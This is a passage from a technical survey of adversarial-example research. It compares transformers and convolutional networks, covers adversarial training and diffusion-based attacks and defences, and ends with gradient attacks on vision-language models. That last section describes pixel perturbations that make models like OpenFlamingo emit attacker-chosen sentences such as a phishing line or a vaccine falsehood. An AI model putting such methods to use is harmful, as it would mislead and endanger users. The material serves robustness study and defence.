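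The claim that adversarial examples exist is now weaker, at least for moderate L2 budgets. For about 70% of CIFAR-10 images, the noised diffusion classifier gives the right answer and almost certainly has no adversarial example within the standard L2 budget of 0.5. At an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the only evidence against their existence comes from failed attacks.

The flow classifiers come close to being a counterexample to the claim that adversarial examples are easy to find. On CIFAR-10, the boundary attack found an undetected adversarial example near every image tested, while the gradient attack found one for at most 6% of them. But Fetaya and colleagues tried only one gradient attack against the detector, and one with a different loss might do better, since simple changes to the loss were enough to break deep Bayes.

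There is also some evidence against universal transfer. Li and colleagues found that perturbations transferred fairly well among their generative classifiers, but not between generative and discriminative ones. Their discriminative models were also built from VAEs, so similar components were not enough to make the two groups share adversarial examples.

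## Vision transformers and other image architectures since 2020

Until 2020, nearly every accurate image classifier was a convolutional network, so most of the evidence about adversarial examples in images came from one family of designs. Vision transformers then reached similar accuracy with very different layers. If convolution caused the weakness, transformers should not have it. Testing this requires separating the effects of architecture and training, which the first comparisons did not do.

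### How a vision transformer differs from a convolutional network

A convolutional network slides small filters, often only three pixels wide, across the image and uses the same weights at every position. Its early layers therefore respond to small areas of the image, and only deeper layers combine distant parts.

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. In every layer, an operation called self-attention then mixes information between all the patches. For each patch i, the network computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and replaces the patch's vector with a weighted average of all the values:

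outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ/√d)

Here d is the length of a query. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with patches of 16 × 16 has 196 patches, so the first layer already compares 38,416 pairs. The weights aᵢⱼ depend on the image, whereas a trained convolutional filter is the same for every image.

### Why transformers first looked more robust

In 2021, Shao and colleagues reported that convolutions seemed to make networks easier to attack and that transformer-like designs resisted attacks better. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that transformers with enough pretraining data coped better with corrupted and unusual images, which is different from resisting attacks. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that such comparisons were unfair. The comparisons were often between ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about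 25 million parameters, and a transformer with about 86 million, and the networks also differed in training data, training time and data augmentation (random alterations of the training images).

Bai's team trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters, for 100 passes through ImageNet. Their accuracies on clean images were 76.9% and 76.8%. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 0.001, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that budget is about a quarter of the gap between adjacent pixel values in an ordinary image file. At the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255, both networks had 0.0% accuracy.

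Adversarial examples therefore do not require convolution. The transformer had a small advantage only against perturbations too small to be preserved in a saved image.

Visible patches produced a larger gap in accuracy between the two models. When an attacker could cover up to a tenth of the image with four textured patches, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. But DeiT-S's training used strong augmentation, including CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. ResNet-50 reached 52.4% when it was trained with CutMix and a second augmentation method.

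Bhojanapalli's finding held up better. DeiT-S beat ResNet-50 by 9.0 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs. Bai and colleagues attributed most of DeiT-S's advantage on unusual images to its architecture. Robustness to unusual images and robustness to an attacker can therefore have different causes.

### Adversarial training

Networks that score zero cannot show which design is better, so useful comparisons start from networks that have learned to resist attack. Adversarial training, the method behind nearly all of them, solves

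minimise over θ: average of [ maximum of L(f_θ(x′), y) over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ]

where θ stands for the network's weights. For each batch of training images, the procedure runs an attack, usually ten steps of PGD, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The attack has to start afresh for every batch because each adjustment changes which perturbations work. This makes training several times as expensive.

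Many recent networks use a variant called TRADES, whose loss is

L(f(x), y) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the network's outputs before and after the attack, and β sets the balance between the two terms.

Adversarial training affects robustness far more than swapping convolution for attention does. In *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. Under 20 steps of a refined PGD attack at 8/255, its accuracy was 4.9% after ordinary training and 50.74% after adversarial training. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.24% to 78.48%.

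Bai and colleagues also trained their two ImageNet networks adversarially. Under AutoAttack, DeiT-S scored 35.50% and ResNet-50 scored 26.41%. The transformer's apparent advantage came from its activation function. ResNet-50 used rectified linear units, whose output has a sharp corner at zero, while DeiT-S used GELU, a similar function without the corner. With GELU, ResNet-50 scored 35.51%.

Even in this comparison, the two models were not trained identically. Adversarial training of ResNet-50 collapsed with the transformer's optimiser and became unstable with its augmentation. DeiT-S lost 8.4 points of robust accuracy under PGD when trained with ResNet-50's settings. Using the same settings for both designs can therefore put one at a disadvantage, so it is better to compare them using settings that suit each.

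### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Transformers need more training data than convolutional networks, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) added images generated by a diffusion model. Their ViT-B/2, a transformer with 2 × 2-pixel patches, reached 56.85% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD when it trained only on real images, and 73.77% when 90% of the training images were generated.

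With 50 million generated images and 2,000 epochs, ViT-B/2 reached 71.31% under AutoAttack. WideResNet-70-16, a convolutional network with three times as many parameters, had reached 70.69% with the same number of images and epochs. The transformer did not train properly with the convolutional network's usual optimiser, so Wu's team used Lion instead. To check whether Lion itself gave an advantage, they tried it on a smaller WideResNet, whose score barely changed (67.42%, against 67.31%).

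Huang, Chen and Lin made the closest comparison on ImageNet in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. They started a transformer, ViT-B/16, and a modern convolutional network, ConvNeXt-B, from weights produced by the same pretraining method, then trained both adversarially at 4/255. They did this with or without two additions: generated images, and an extra loss that pulls the classifier's internal features towards those of a diffusion model. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack. None of the networks was trained on L2 attacks.

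| Training | ConvNeXt-B, 4/255 | ViT-B/16, 4/255 | ConvNeXt-B, L2 budget 2 | ViT-B/16, L2 budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 49.40 | 51.62 | 40.01 | 53.26 |
| With the extra loss | 51.77 | 52.95 | 44.65 | 55.41 |
| With generated images | 54.34 | 54.88 | 43.54 | 50.75 |
| With both | 56.42 | 55.53 | 47.64 | 55.81 |

At 4/255, the two designs differ by at most 2.2 points, and which one is better depends on the training. Under the L2 budget, the transformer leads by 7 to 13 points in every row. Architecture can therefore matter a good deal for attacks that training did not cover.

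The two families also overlap. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* replaces the step that cuts an image into patches with a few convolutional layers and reports that this makes both transformers and ConvNeXts more robust, especially against attacks not used in training.

The next table compares several kinds of change. The CIFAR-10 figures for WideResNets and for network size come from RobustBench, and the budgets are standard.

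| Change | What stays the same | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary to adversarial training, with 20 million generated images | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 67.3 |
| Real images only to 90% generated images | ViT-B/2, CIFAR-10 | 56.9 | 73.8 |
| PreActResNet-18 to the much larger WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated images, CIFAR-10 | 58.5 | 66.1 |
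| Rectified linear units to GELU | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 26.4 | 35.5 |
| WideResNet-28-10 to ViT-B/2 | 20 million generated images, CIFAR-10 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B to ViT-B/16 | Adversarial training, ImageNet | 49.4 | 51.6 |

The second row uses PGD and the others use AutoAttack, which is usually slightly stronger. In the fifth row, the WideResNet also trained for nearly five times as many epochs. Neither difference affects the broad pattern. Robust accuracy changes by tens of points with the training, by somewhat less than ten with the size or activation function, and by one or two with the switch from convolution to attention.

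### Transfer between the two families

In 2021, Mahmood, Mahmood and van Dijk found that perturbations made for transformers seldom fooled convolutional networks, and vice versa. By contrast, researchers had found substantial transfer between many earlier classifiers.

The weak transfer gave little protection against an attacker who knew both networks. The same team combined the gradients of a transformer and a convolutional network and found single perturbations that fooled both. An attack on only one network usually does not find such perturbations.

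Later attacks also improved transfer from a single transformer. Naseer and colleagues treated each of the transformer's intermediate layers as an extra classifier and attacked all of them together. The resulting perturbation relied less on details of the final layers and fooled convolutional networks much more often. The low transfer rates of 2021 were partly due to limitations of the attacks, so they are weak evidence that transformers and convolutional networks have separate weaknesses.

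### Designs that looked like exceptions

Some designs have scored well under AutoAttack because of an unusual component. One is a neural ODE block, which replaces a stack of layers with a differential equation solved numerically. Another is MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations of each internal feature around its average. Designers added both to networks that were already adversarially trained, so the last column gives the score of the network without the addition. RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, which provides a check on the AutoAttack scores.

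| Addition | Dataset | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Network without the addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 71.28 | 64.20 | 66.56 |
| MeanSparse, on WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 75.28 | 73.10 | 73.71 |
| MeanSparse, on RaWideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 72.08 | 68.94 | 71.07 |
| MeanSparse, on WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 44.78 | 42.25 | 42.66 |

In all four cases, the modified network scored lower than the original under the stronger attack. The apparent gains came from gradient masking. For MeanSparse, the attack used a smooth approximation of the component to compute gradients. For the neural ODE, adding perturbations computed on the original network was enough.

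Tramèr and colleagues broke the design that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. It also appears on the leaderboard, where it scores 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% under the best known attack.

Sun and colleagues propose another exception, arguing that ordinary networks are already fairly robust in their middle layers. Their method compares an image's features at each layer with the average features of each class, flags images that match no class well, and classifies the flagged images using their middle-layer features. With this method, an ordinary ResNet-18 scored 46.1% under attack instead of 4.9%. But the attack targeted only the network's final answer, not the new method, and Sun and colleagues chose the middle layers by how well each one classified adversarial examples. The 46.1% does not yet show that the network is robust, because an adaptive attack could also push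 the middle layers towards another class. Sabour and colleagues did this to a classifier's hidden activations in 2015.

Capsule networks group units into small vectors or matrices that represent parts of an object and their positions, and each group "votes" on what the whole object is. In 2018, Hinton, Sabour and Frosst reported that a capsule network resisted white-box attacks better than a convolutional network, but resisted transferred perturbations no better. An advantage against white-box attacks alone can be a sign of gradient masking. Gu, Wu and Tresp later attacked the votes directly, bypassing the step that combines them, and this worked much better than attacking the final output.

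Spiking networks present a similar difficulty because their units communicate through all-or-nothing pulses, which have no useful derivative. An attacker has to substitute a smooth function, and Xu and colleagues found in 2022 that the success of a white-box attack depended heavily on which function the attacker chose. A spiking network that survives one such attack may therefore fail under another. The detector EMS-YOLO, which resisted transferred perturbations but not white-box attacks, is a spiking network.

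State-space vision models, such as VMamba, pass information along sequences of patches instead of comparing every pair. Du, Li and Xu reported in 2024 that VMamba resisted attacks better than comparable transformers, though they found weaknesses as the models grew. Early studies made similar claims for transformers. Giving VMamba and transformers the same adversarial training would test whether VMamba's advantage holds.

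### Records on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In April 2026, the top network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard had 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.68% clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network has 44.04% robust accuracy on the same leaderboard. Wu and colleagues beat the top entry with a larger transformer, ViT-L/2, which reached 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images after 10,000 epochs. RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or optimisation when classifying, so diffusion classifiers cannot appear there.

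*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 62.12% as the highest ImageNet score at 4/255. This score comes from adding MeanSparse to Swin-L, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows. The true figure is probably lower, since stronger attacks lowered every MeanSparse score in the table above by two to three points. Scores have still risen quickly since 2022, when *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* listed 47.42% for Swin-B, a smaller version of Swin-L.

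Making a network robust still lowers its accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared networks from RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture. The robust networks' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, both under L-infinity budgets.

### Would more scale solve the problem?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who trained the 73.71% network, also estimated how far adversarial training could go. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted the loss under attack with

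L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. Poorer images raise both B and E.

The fit implies that parameters and images should grow at about the same rate. With 100 times as much computation, it is best to use roughly 9 times as many parameters and 11 times as many images. Earlier record-setting networks had been too large for their data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained according to the fit, scored 71.59%, almost a percentage point more than an older network with 267 million parameters and the same training budget.

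The fit also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. This extrapolates far beyond the experiments and covers only WideResNets with one training method, but the prediction of slow progress looks right so far. ViT-L/2 beat the 2024 record by only 1.3 points, and Huang, Chen and Lin raised the robust accuracy of the smaller ViT-B/2 by 0.7 points, to 72.03%.

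The predicted accuracy ceiling exists partly because the attack makes some test images unclear even to people. Bartoldson and colleagues showed the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack to three members of the team and to GPT-4. They judged 727 of the images invalid because the altered picture no longer clearly showed its original subject. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. If people classified all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. This estimate is rough because the only human viewers were three team members.

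Invalid images do not count as adversarial examples, and the network also got 632 of the 2,629 images wrong before any attack. That leaves between 1,270 and 1,902 adversarial examples, or 13% to 19% of the 10,000 test images, whereas AutoAttack fools an ordinarily trained WideResNet on all 10,000. So for the best networks, it is no longer clear that a typical CIFAR-10 image has an adversarial example within 8/255. A better attack could still find more, and the strongest proofs rule out adversarial examples within this limit for only about 40% of images, on much less accurate networks.

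## Diffusion models as targets and as filters

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and much of that noise is far stronger than an adversarial perturbation. In 2022, researchers began using diffusion models to clean adversarial images before a classifier sees them. A year later, other teams found that faint changes to a photograph could ruin the images that Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, produced from it. One might have expected a model trained on much stronger noise to ignore such changes. Later experiments looked for the part of the model that these attacks exploit.

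### Latent and pixel diffusion

At step t, the noisy image is a mixture of the original image x and Gaussian noise ε,

xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step t rises. The denoiser is the network that predicts ε from xₜ and t.

Running this process on every pixel of a large picture takes a lot of computation. *BlurGuard* (2025) describes two ways to reduce it. A latent diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, compresses the image into a latent code z with a VAE's encoder. It adds and removes noise in z, and a decoder turns the finished code into a picture. A cascaded model generates a small picture directly in pixels, without an encoder, and further diffusion models enlarge it.

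A user can edit a photograph with SDEdit by adding noise up to an intermediate step and letting a diffusion model remove it, usually guided by a text prompt. A user can also fine-tune the model on a few pictures to imitate a person or an artist. As with the GANs that edit faces, the attacker is usually someone who alters their own pictures before publishing them so that such edits or imitations fail.

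### Attacks on the encoder and through the denoiser

PhotoGuard, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2023, has two versions. The encoder attack is the latent attack of Kos and colleagues with a fixed perturbation budget. The diffusion attack is optimized through the whole editing process to make the edited picture match a target picture. This requires gradients through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory.

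AdvDM, which Liang and colleagues published the same year, is a cheaper way to attack the denoising. It maximises the model's own training loss,

average over t and ε of ‖ε̂(zₜ, t) − ε‖²

where zₜ is the noisy code of the altered photograph and ε̂ is the denoiser's prediction. Each round of PGD draws a random step and random noise, so the attacker never has to run a full edit. The gradient still passes through the encoder on its way back to the pixels.

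Xue and Chen (2024) compared these attacks at a budget of 16/255 in *Pixel is a Barrier*. They measured the damage by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which rises as a set of generated images becomes less like a reference set. Edits of unprotected pictures scored 166. AdvDM raised the score to 297, and PhotoGuard's encoder attack, which ignores the denoiser, did more damage, raising it to 375.

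Two variants of AdvDM also suggest that the denoiser matters less to the attack than the attack's loss function implies. One uses only the encoder's derivatives and skips the denoiser's, which *DIA* (2025) describes as treating the denoiser's derivative as the identity. This variant scored 299, about the same as the full attack. The other lowers the denoising loss instead of raising it, which should make the denoiser's task easier, but the edits still worsened, with a score of 221.

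### Pixel models under the same attack

All these attacks targeted latent models. Xue and Chen ran PGD on the denoising loss of three latent models and three pixel-space models, then edited the altered images with SDEdit. The table shows the FID of the edits.

| Model | Type | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Latent | 44 | 114 | 178 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latent | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
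| DiT | Latent | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixel | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | Pixel | 186 | 187 | 188 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | Pixel | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 |

The latent models are vulnerable whether the denoiser is a transformer, as in DiT, or a convolutional U-Net, as in Stable Diffusion. PhotoGuard's diffusion attack and a newer targeted attack also failed on pixel models, although Xue and Chen support this with example pictures instead of scores.

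The attack had some effect on the pixel models. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between Guided Diffusion's edits and the original pictures fell from 0.66 to 0.57 at 16/255, while Stable Diffusion 1.4's fell from 0.68 to 0.34. The result for stage II of DeepFloyd IF is weaker evidence than it looks, because that stage also receives a copy of the picture at 64 × 64 pixels, which the attack left unchanged. The model could therefore recover much of the picture from that copy.

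Xue and Chen blame the encoder, citing earlier measurements in which it made perturbations up to ten times as large. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, a perturbation of 16/255 becomes about 0.125. At the step where image and noise have equal weight, both are multiplied by 0.71. The perturbation is then at most 0.09 per pixel, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.71. If an encoder had first made the perturbation ten times as large, it could reach about 0.9, which is more than the noise's standard deviation.

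Size cannot be the whole explanation, because training on random noise did little to protect Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier. Xue and Chen point out that denoisers train on noise of many strengths. Drawing fresh noise for each edit may also help, because the attacker then needs a perturbation that works on average, as with the diffusion classifiers.

### How much of the weakness is in the encoder?

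The six models differ in size, training data and resolution, as well as in whether they have an encoder. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test on Stable Diffusion in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*. They applied PGD to the latent codes, bypassing the encoder, and fine-tuned the model on the altered codes. When decoded, these codes gave images with an odd change of style. The fine-tuned model produced similar images, without the severe damage that attacks through the encoder cause. The denoiser therefore seems to have learned more or less what the codes contained.

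If this explanation is right, attacks on latent diffusion models largely repeat the earlier results on VAEs. A small change to the image moves its latent code a long way, and the rest of the model works normally on the wrong code. Kuzina and colleagues' correction of attacked codes on MNIST and GRILL's attack on DiffAE fit this pattern. Latent diffusion models would then add little independent evidence that adversarial examples are general, though pixel-space models might be an exception.

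A later result complicates this account. *DeContext as Defense* (2025) tried a denoising-loss attack on newer editing models, which encode the photograph and pass the code to a transformer as a separate, noise-free input. The attack had no meaningful effect, although its gradient passed through an encoder, so a gradient path through an encoder is not enough to make this kind of attack work. The test doesn't show that these encoders are robust, because the attack did not try to change the code directly.

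The other result is a more successful attack on pixel models, AtkPDM, from *Pixel Is Not a Barrier* (Shih, Peng and colleagues, 2025). It targets the features in the middle of the denoiser's U-Net instead of the denoiser's output.

1. Add noise to the original and the altered picture.
2. Run both through the denoiser and record the features in its middle block.
3. Change the altered picture to push the two sets of features apart.
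4. If a separate image classifier's features show that the altered picture has drifted too far from the original, pull it back.

They measured the perceptual difference between edits of the original and edits of the altered picture, where 0 means identical. For pictures of churches, AdvDM caused a difference of 0.17 and AtkPDM caused 0.40. For cats, the figures were 0.10 and 0.39. Both attacks changed the input by an average of about ten of the 255 steps, so the size of the change does not explain AtkPDM's larger effect. As with DRAW, the model seemed more robust than it was partly because an attack had targeted the wrong quantity.

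A second version of AtkPDM searches over the codes of an unrelated VAE, which keeps the altered pictures more natural. It was less effective, with differences of 0.33 for churches and 0.18 for cats. Shih and colleagues conclude that pixel models resist pixel-level perturbations but not perceptual ones. AtkPDM has no fixed limit per pixel, so its results do not directly contradict Xue and Chen's, which used a limit of 16/255, but they show that pixel models have a weakness the earlier attacks missed. Pixel models still look much harder to attack than latent ones.

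### Removing protective perturbations

Adversarial examples protect photographs less well because pixel models resist them. Anyone who wants to edit a protected picture can first add a little noise and then remove it with a pixel model. Xue and Chen did this with DeepFloyd IF on pictures protected by AdvDM. The FID of the edits fell from 297 to 161, slightly below the 166 for unprotected pictures, while JPEG compression left it at 296.

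Cleaning the pictures with a latent model did not help either. The score was 300 for AdvDM and rose from 375 to 385 for PhotoGuard. Xue and Chen attribute this to perturbations transferring well between latent models. Some of these models share an encoder, which would make the transfer unsurprising.

Yang and colleagues tried to create perturbations that survive cleaning. They argue that a pixel model used as a cleaner is hard to attack because it has no vulnerable encoder, its weights stay fixed, and it adds too little noise for an attacker to change the picture's overall structure. Their method, AntiPure, therefore targets fine detail instead, by strengthening the high frequencies in small patches of the cleaned picture. It also looks for inputs on which the denoiser's prediction barely changes when it is given the wrong timestep, so that the denoiser is less able to adjust to the amount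 of noise.

The test of AntiPure used DreamBooth, which teaches Stable Diffusion a new face from a few photographs, and measured how similar the generated faces were to the real person. Without protection or cleaning, the similarity was 0.69. With an older protection called Anti-DreamBooth, similarity rose from 0.60 after 10 rounds of cleaning to 0.64 after 40, as the cleaning weakened the protection. With AntiPure, similarity fell from 0.64 to 0.60. The generated faces had visible artefacts but still resembled the person.

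This is a modest success, and AntiPure needs full access to the cleaning model. Some of the loss could also come from the cleaning itself, since 40 rounds may damage any photograph, and Yang and colleagues give no figures for unprotected photographs after cleaning.

### Diffusion as a filter in front of a classifier

DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, defends a classifier by cleaning its input images. It adds a fixed amount of noise to each image to mask any adversarial perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and restore the image. The result is meant to be clean enough for an ordinary classifier to label correctly. Neither network needs adversarial training.

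Stronger attacks reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 71.29% to 44.53%, though it had at first appeared to rival adversarial training. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) collects similar figures from other tests. The original evaluation used AutoAttack with estimated gradients and gave 70.64%. One re-evaluation computed the full gradients through the denoising steps and averaged them over many random draws of the noise, which gave 46.84%. Another gave 45.83%.

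Chen and colleagues, who built the Robust Diffusion Classifier, noticed that when an attack on DiffPure succeeded, the diffusion model's output still showed the original subject but kept enough of the perturbation to fool the classifier. The failure was therefore mainly in the ordinary classifier behind the filter. This fits the evidence that pixel diffusion models are hard to steer towards a different picture, and it shows how little of a perturbation is enough to fool an ordinary classifier.

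### Compression and randomness

Yuezhang and Wei found that DiffPure moves adversarial images farther from the clean originals, although Nie and colleagues had suggested that it recovers the clean image. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance between adversarial images and their originals rose from 1.08 before filtering to 3.64 after. Filtering also moved images with ordinary random noise farther from the originals.

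Most of this movement comes from the filter's randomness. When Yuezhang and Wei filtered the same image repeatedly with different noise, the directions it moved in had an average correlation of only 0.22. When they fixed the noise and varied the image slightly, the correlation was 0.93. They estimate that the noise affects the output about 170 times as much as the variation in the image does.

When the noise is held fixed, the filter also brings nearby images closer together as it moves them to a new place, which makes a perturbation smaller. A cloud of slightly different images with an average radius of 1.00 shrank to 0.24 after filtering with the same noise, but grew to 3.28 with fresh noise each time.

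A simple case shows why denoising compresses. Suppose the data follow a Gaussian distribution with variance λ in some direction, and a denoiser receives an image with added noise of variance σ². Its best estimate multiplies the image's deviation from the mean by

λ / (λ + σ²)

If two images receive the same noise, the difference between them shrinks by this factor too. With σ = 0.1, a difference keeps 99% of its size in a direction where the data have a standard deviation of 1, but only 1% where the standard deviation is 0.01. Yuezhang and Wei find the same pattern in real diffusion models, which mostly preserve changes that turn one plausible image into another and shrink the rest.

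They therefore split DiffPure's measured robustness into two parts:

measured robustness = robustness with the noise fixed + extra robustness from randomness

The first part was larger for filters that compressed more. The paper regards the second part as gradient masking. The best perturbation for one draw of the noise points in a different direction from the best one for another, so an attack that averages over draws is not ideal for any of them. Averaging is the standard way to attack random defences, but here it leaves part of the masking in place.

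The first part seems to be small. When Liu and colleagues gave the attacker the noise in advance, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 16.8%. A real attacker would not know the noise, so the randomness may offer some practical protection if the attacker cannot submit the same picture many times. But for any fixed noise, the combined system still has adversarial examples near most images, and gradient search finds them.

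The remaining weakness is plausible because ordinary classifiers are so sensitive. Compression to about a quarter of its size would reduce the largest perturbation that 8/255 allows from an L2 norm of 1.7 to about 0.4. Carlini and Wagner needed an average of only 0.33 to give a CIFAR-10 image a chosen wrong label. The comparison is rough, since an attacker can look for directions that the filter compresses less than average.

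### Classifiers built on diffusion features

In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes added noise to an image, ran it through a frozen diffusion model trained without labels, and took the features from one block of its U-Net. They trained a small classifier, or head, on these features, using either a single linear layer or a single attention layer.

On CIFAR-10, one attention head classified 81% of clean images correctly and 46% under AutoAttack. Another, which used noisier images, scored 73% on clean images and 56% under attack. An ordinarily trained vision transformer scored 97.88% on clean images and zero under attack. Yagoda and colleagues acknowledge that the best adversarially trained networks do better than their heads.

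In the same results, APGD alone left lower accuracy than AutoAttack did, only 33.4% for the first head and 44.4% for the second. This should not happen, because AutoAttack includes APGD and counts an image as misclassified if any of its attacks succeeds. Randomness is a likely cause, since the classifier adds fresh noise each time it processes an image. A perturbation that succeeds during the search may fail when the final accuracy is measured.

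In February 2026, Huang, Chen and Lin retested the first of these heads in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, using the same block and noise level. When they averaged the attack's gradients over the model's randomness, the head's robust accuracy fell from 46.0% to 17.3%. They did not report retesting the second head.

They also trained a linear head on the features of a different diffusion model and held the noise constant, which removes this source of masking. The resulting classifier resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary classifier but was far less robust than an adversarially trained one. The features therefore seem to provide some real robustness, though much less than the 2025 results suggested.

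Such features are more useful for guiding adversarial training, as in the team's ImageNet comparison. On CIFAR-10, with a million generated images, using them this way raised a WideResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack from 63.35% to 64.09% at an L∞ budget of 8/255, and from 66.70% to 69.19% at an L2 budget of 0.5.

Huang, Chen and Lin then tested whether noisy training images alone explain the benefit. They trained the same type of U-Net encoder to classify equally noisy images. This encoder was about as accurate as a linear head on diffusion features, but using the encoder's features as the guide made the WideResNet less robust. The benefit therefore seems to come more from learning to remove noise than from training on noisy images.

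## Language models, vision-language models and game-playing agents

Most of the networks discussed so far take images as input, and an attacker can change an image by amounts that make no difference to a person. A language model takes words as input and a Go program takes the positions of stones, which are discrete and can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Vision-language models are an intermediate case because they take both text and images, so an attacker can still make small changes to the pixels.

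### Captions and answers under a pixel budget

Most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns the picture into a series of vectors. A small connecting network converts these into the kind of vectors the language model receives for words. The language model then generates the answer one token at a time. Many open models use the encoder from CLIP, a 2021 model that learned to match pictures with captions.

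If a correct caption consists of the tokens y₁ to yₘ, an untargeted attack solves

maximise − Σ log p(yᵢ | earlier tokens, x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

PGD works here as it does on a classifier, with the loss summed over the tokens. A targeted attack instead maximizes the probability of a sentence the attacker chooses.

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, attacked OpenFlamingo, an open model with nine billion parameters, using 500 steps of APGD. They scored captions by CIDEr, which measures how many phrases a caption shares with human captions of the same picture and can exceed 100. For questions, the table shows the percentage of correct answers.

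| Test | No attack | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 84.0 | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 59.6 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| OK-VQA questions (%) | 34.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| VizWiz questions (%) | 17.9 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

Human captions shuffled at random among the COCO pictures score about 3. At a perturbation size of 4/255, the model's captions scored lower than that.

Making the model write an exact sentence was harder. With perturbations limited to 1/255, the attack produced "Please reset your password" for 52% of pictures, but a longer false claim about vaccination for only 4%. At 4/255, the success rates were 100% and 84%. The targeted attack also needed more steps. In a test on 100 pictures at 1/255, ten steps lowered the caption score to 38.6, but the targeted attack never succeeded with that many. It succeeded 12% of the time with 100 steps and 83% with 5,000.

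The later *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) found much smaller effects, probably because its attack was weak. It used 5 to 30 steps of PGD. At 8/255, accuracy on VQAv2 questions fell from 87.4% to 79.0% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 42.8% to 33.0% for Llama 3.2 Vision. Llama's accuracy then rose to 36.2% at 16/255, although the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. Even at 255/255, where the attacker can replace the picture with any other, LLaVA answered 51.4% of the questions correctly. Llama's results are hard to interpret because its accuracy without an attack was far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, a gap that Fox and colleagues attribute mainly to their own setup.

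A model can guess the answers to some questions without seeing the picture, but a stronger attack can push its accuracy below that level. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B at 8/255. A 100-step attack against a single correct answer per question lowered its VQAv2 accuracy from 75.5% to 26.3%. When they used several correct answers per question and repeated the attack at higher numerical precision on the pictures the model still got right, accuracy fell to zero. The same procedure lowered the COCO caption score from 121.3 to 1.6.

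These results support the claim that adversarial examples exist for vision-language models and can be found, using perturbations no larger than those used for classifiers. Gradient search finds them easily when any wrong answer will do, but needs many more steps to make the model produce a particular sentence.

### How much of the weakness is in the image encoder?

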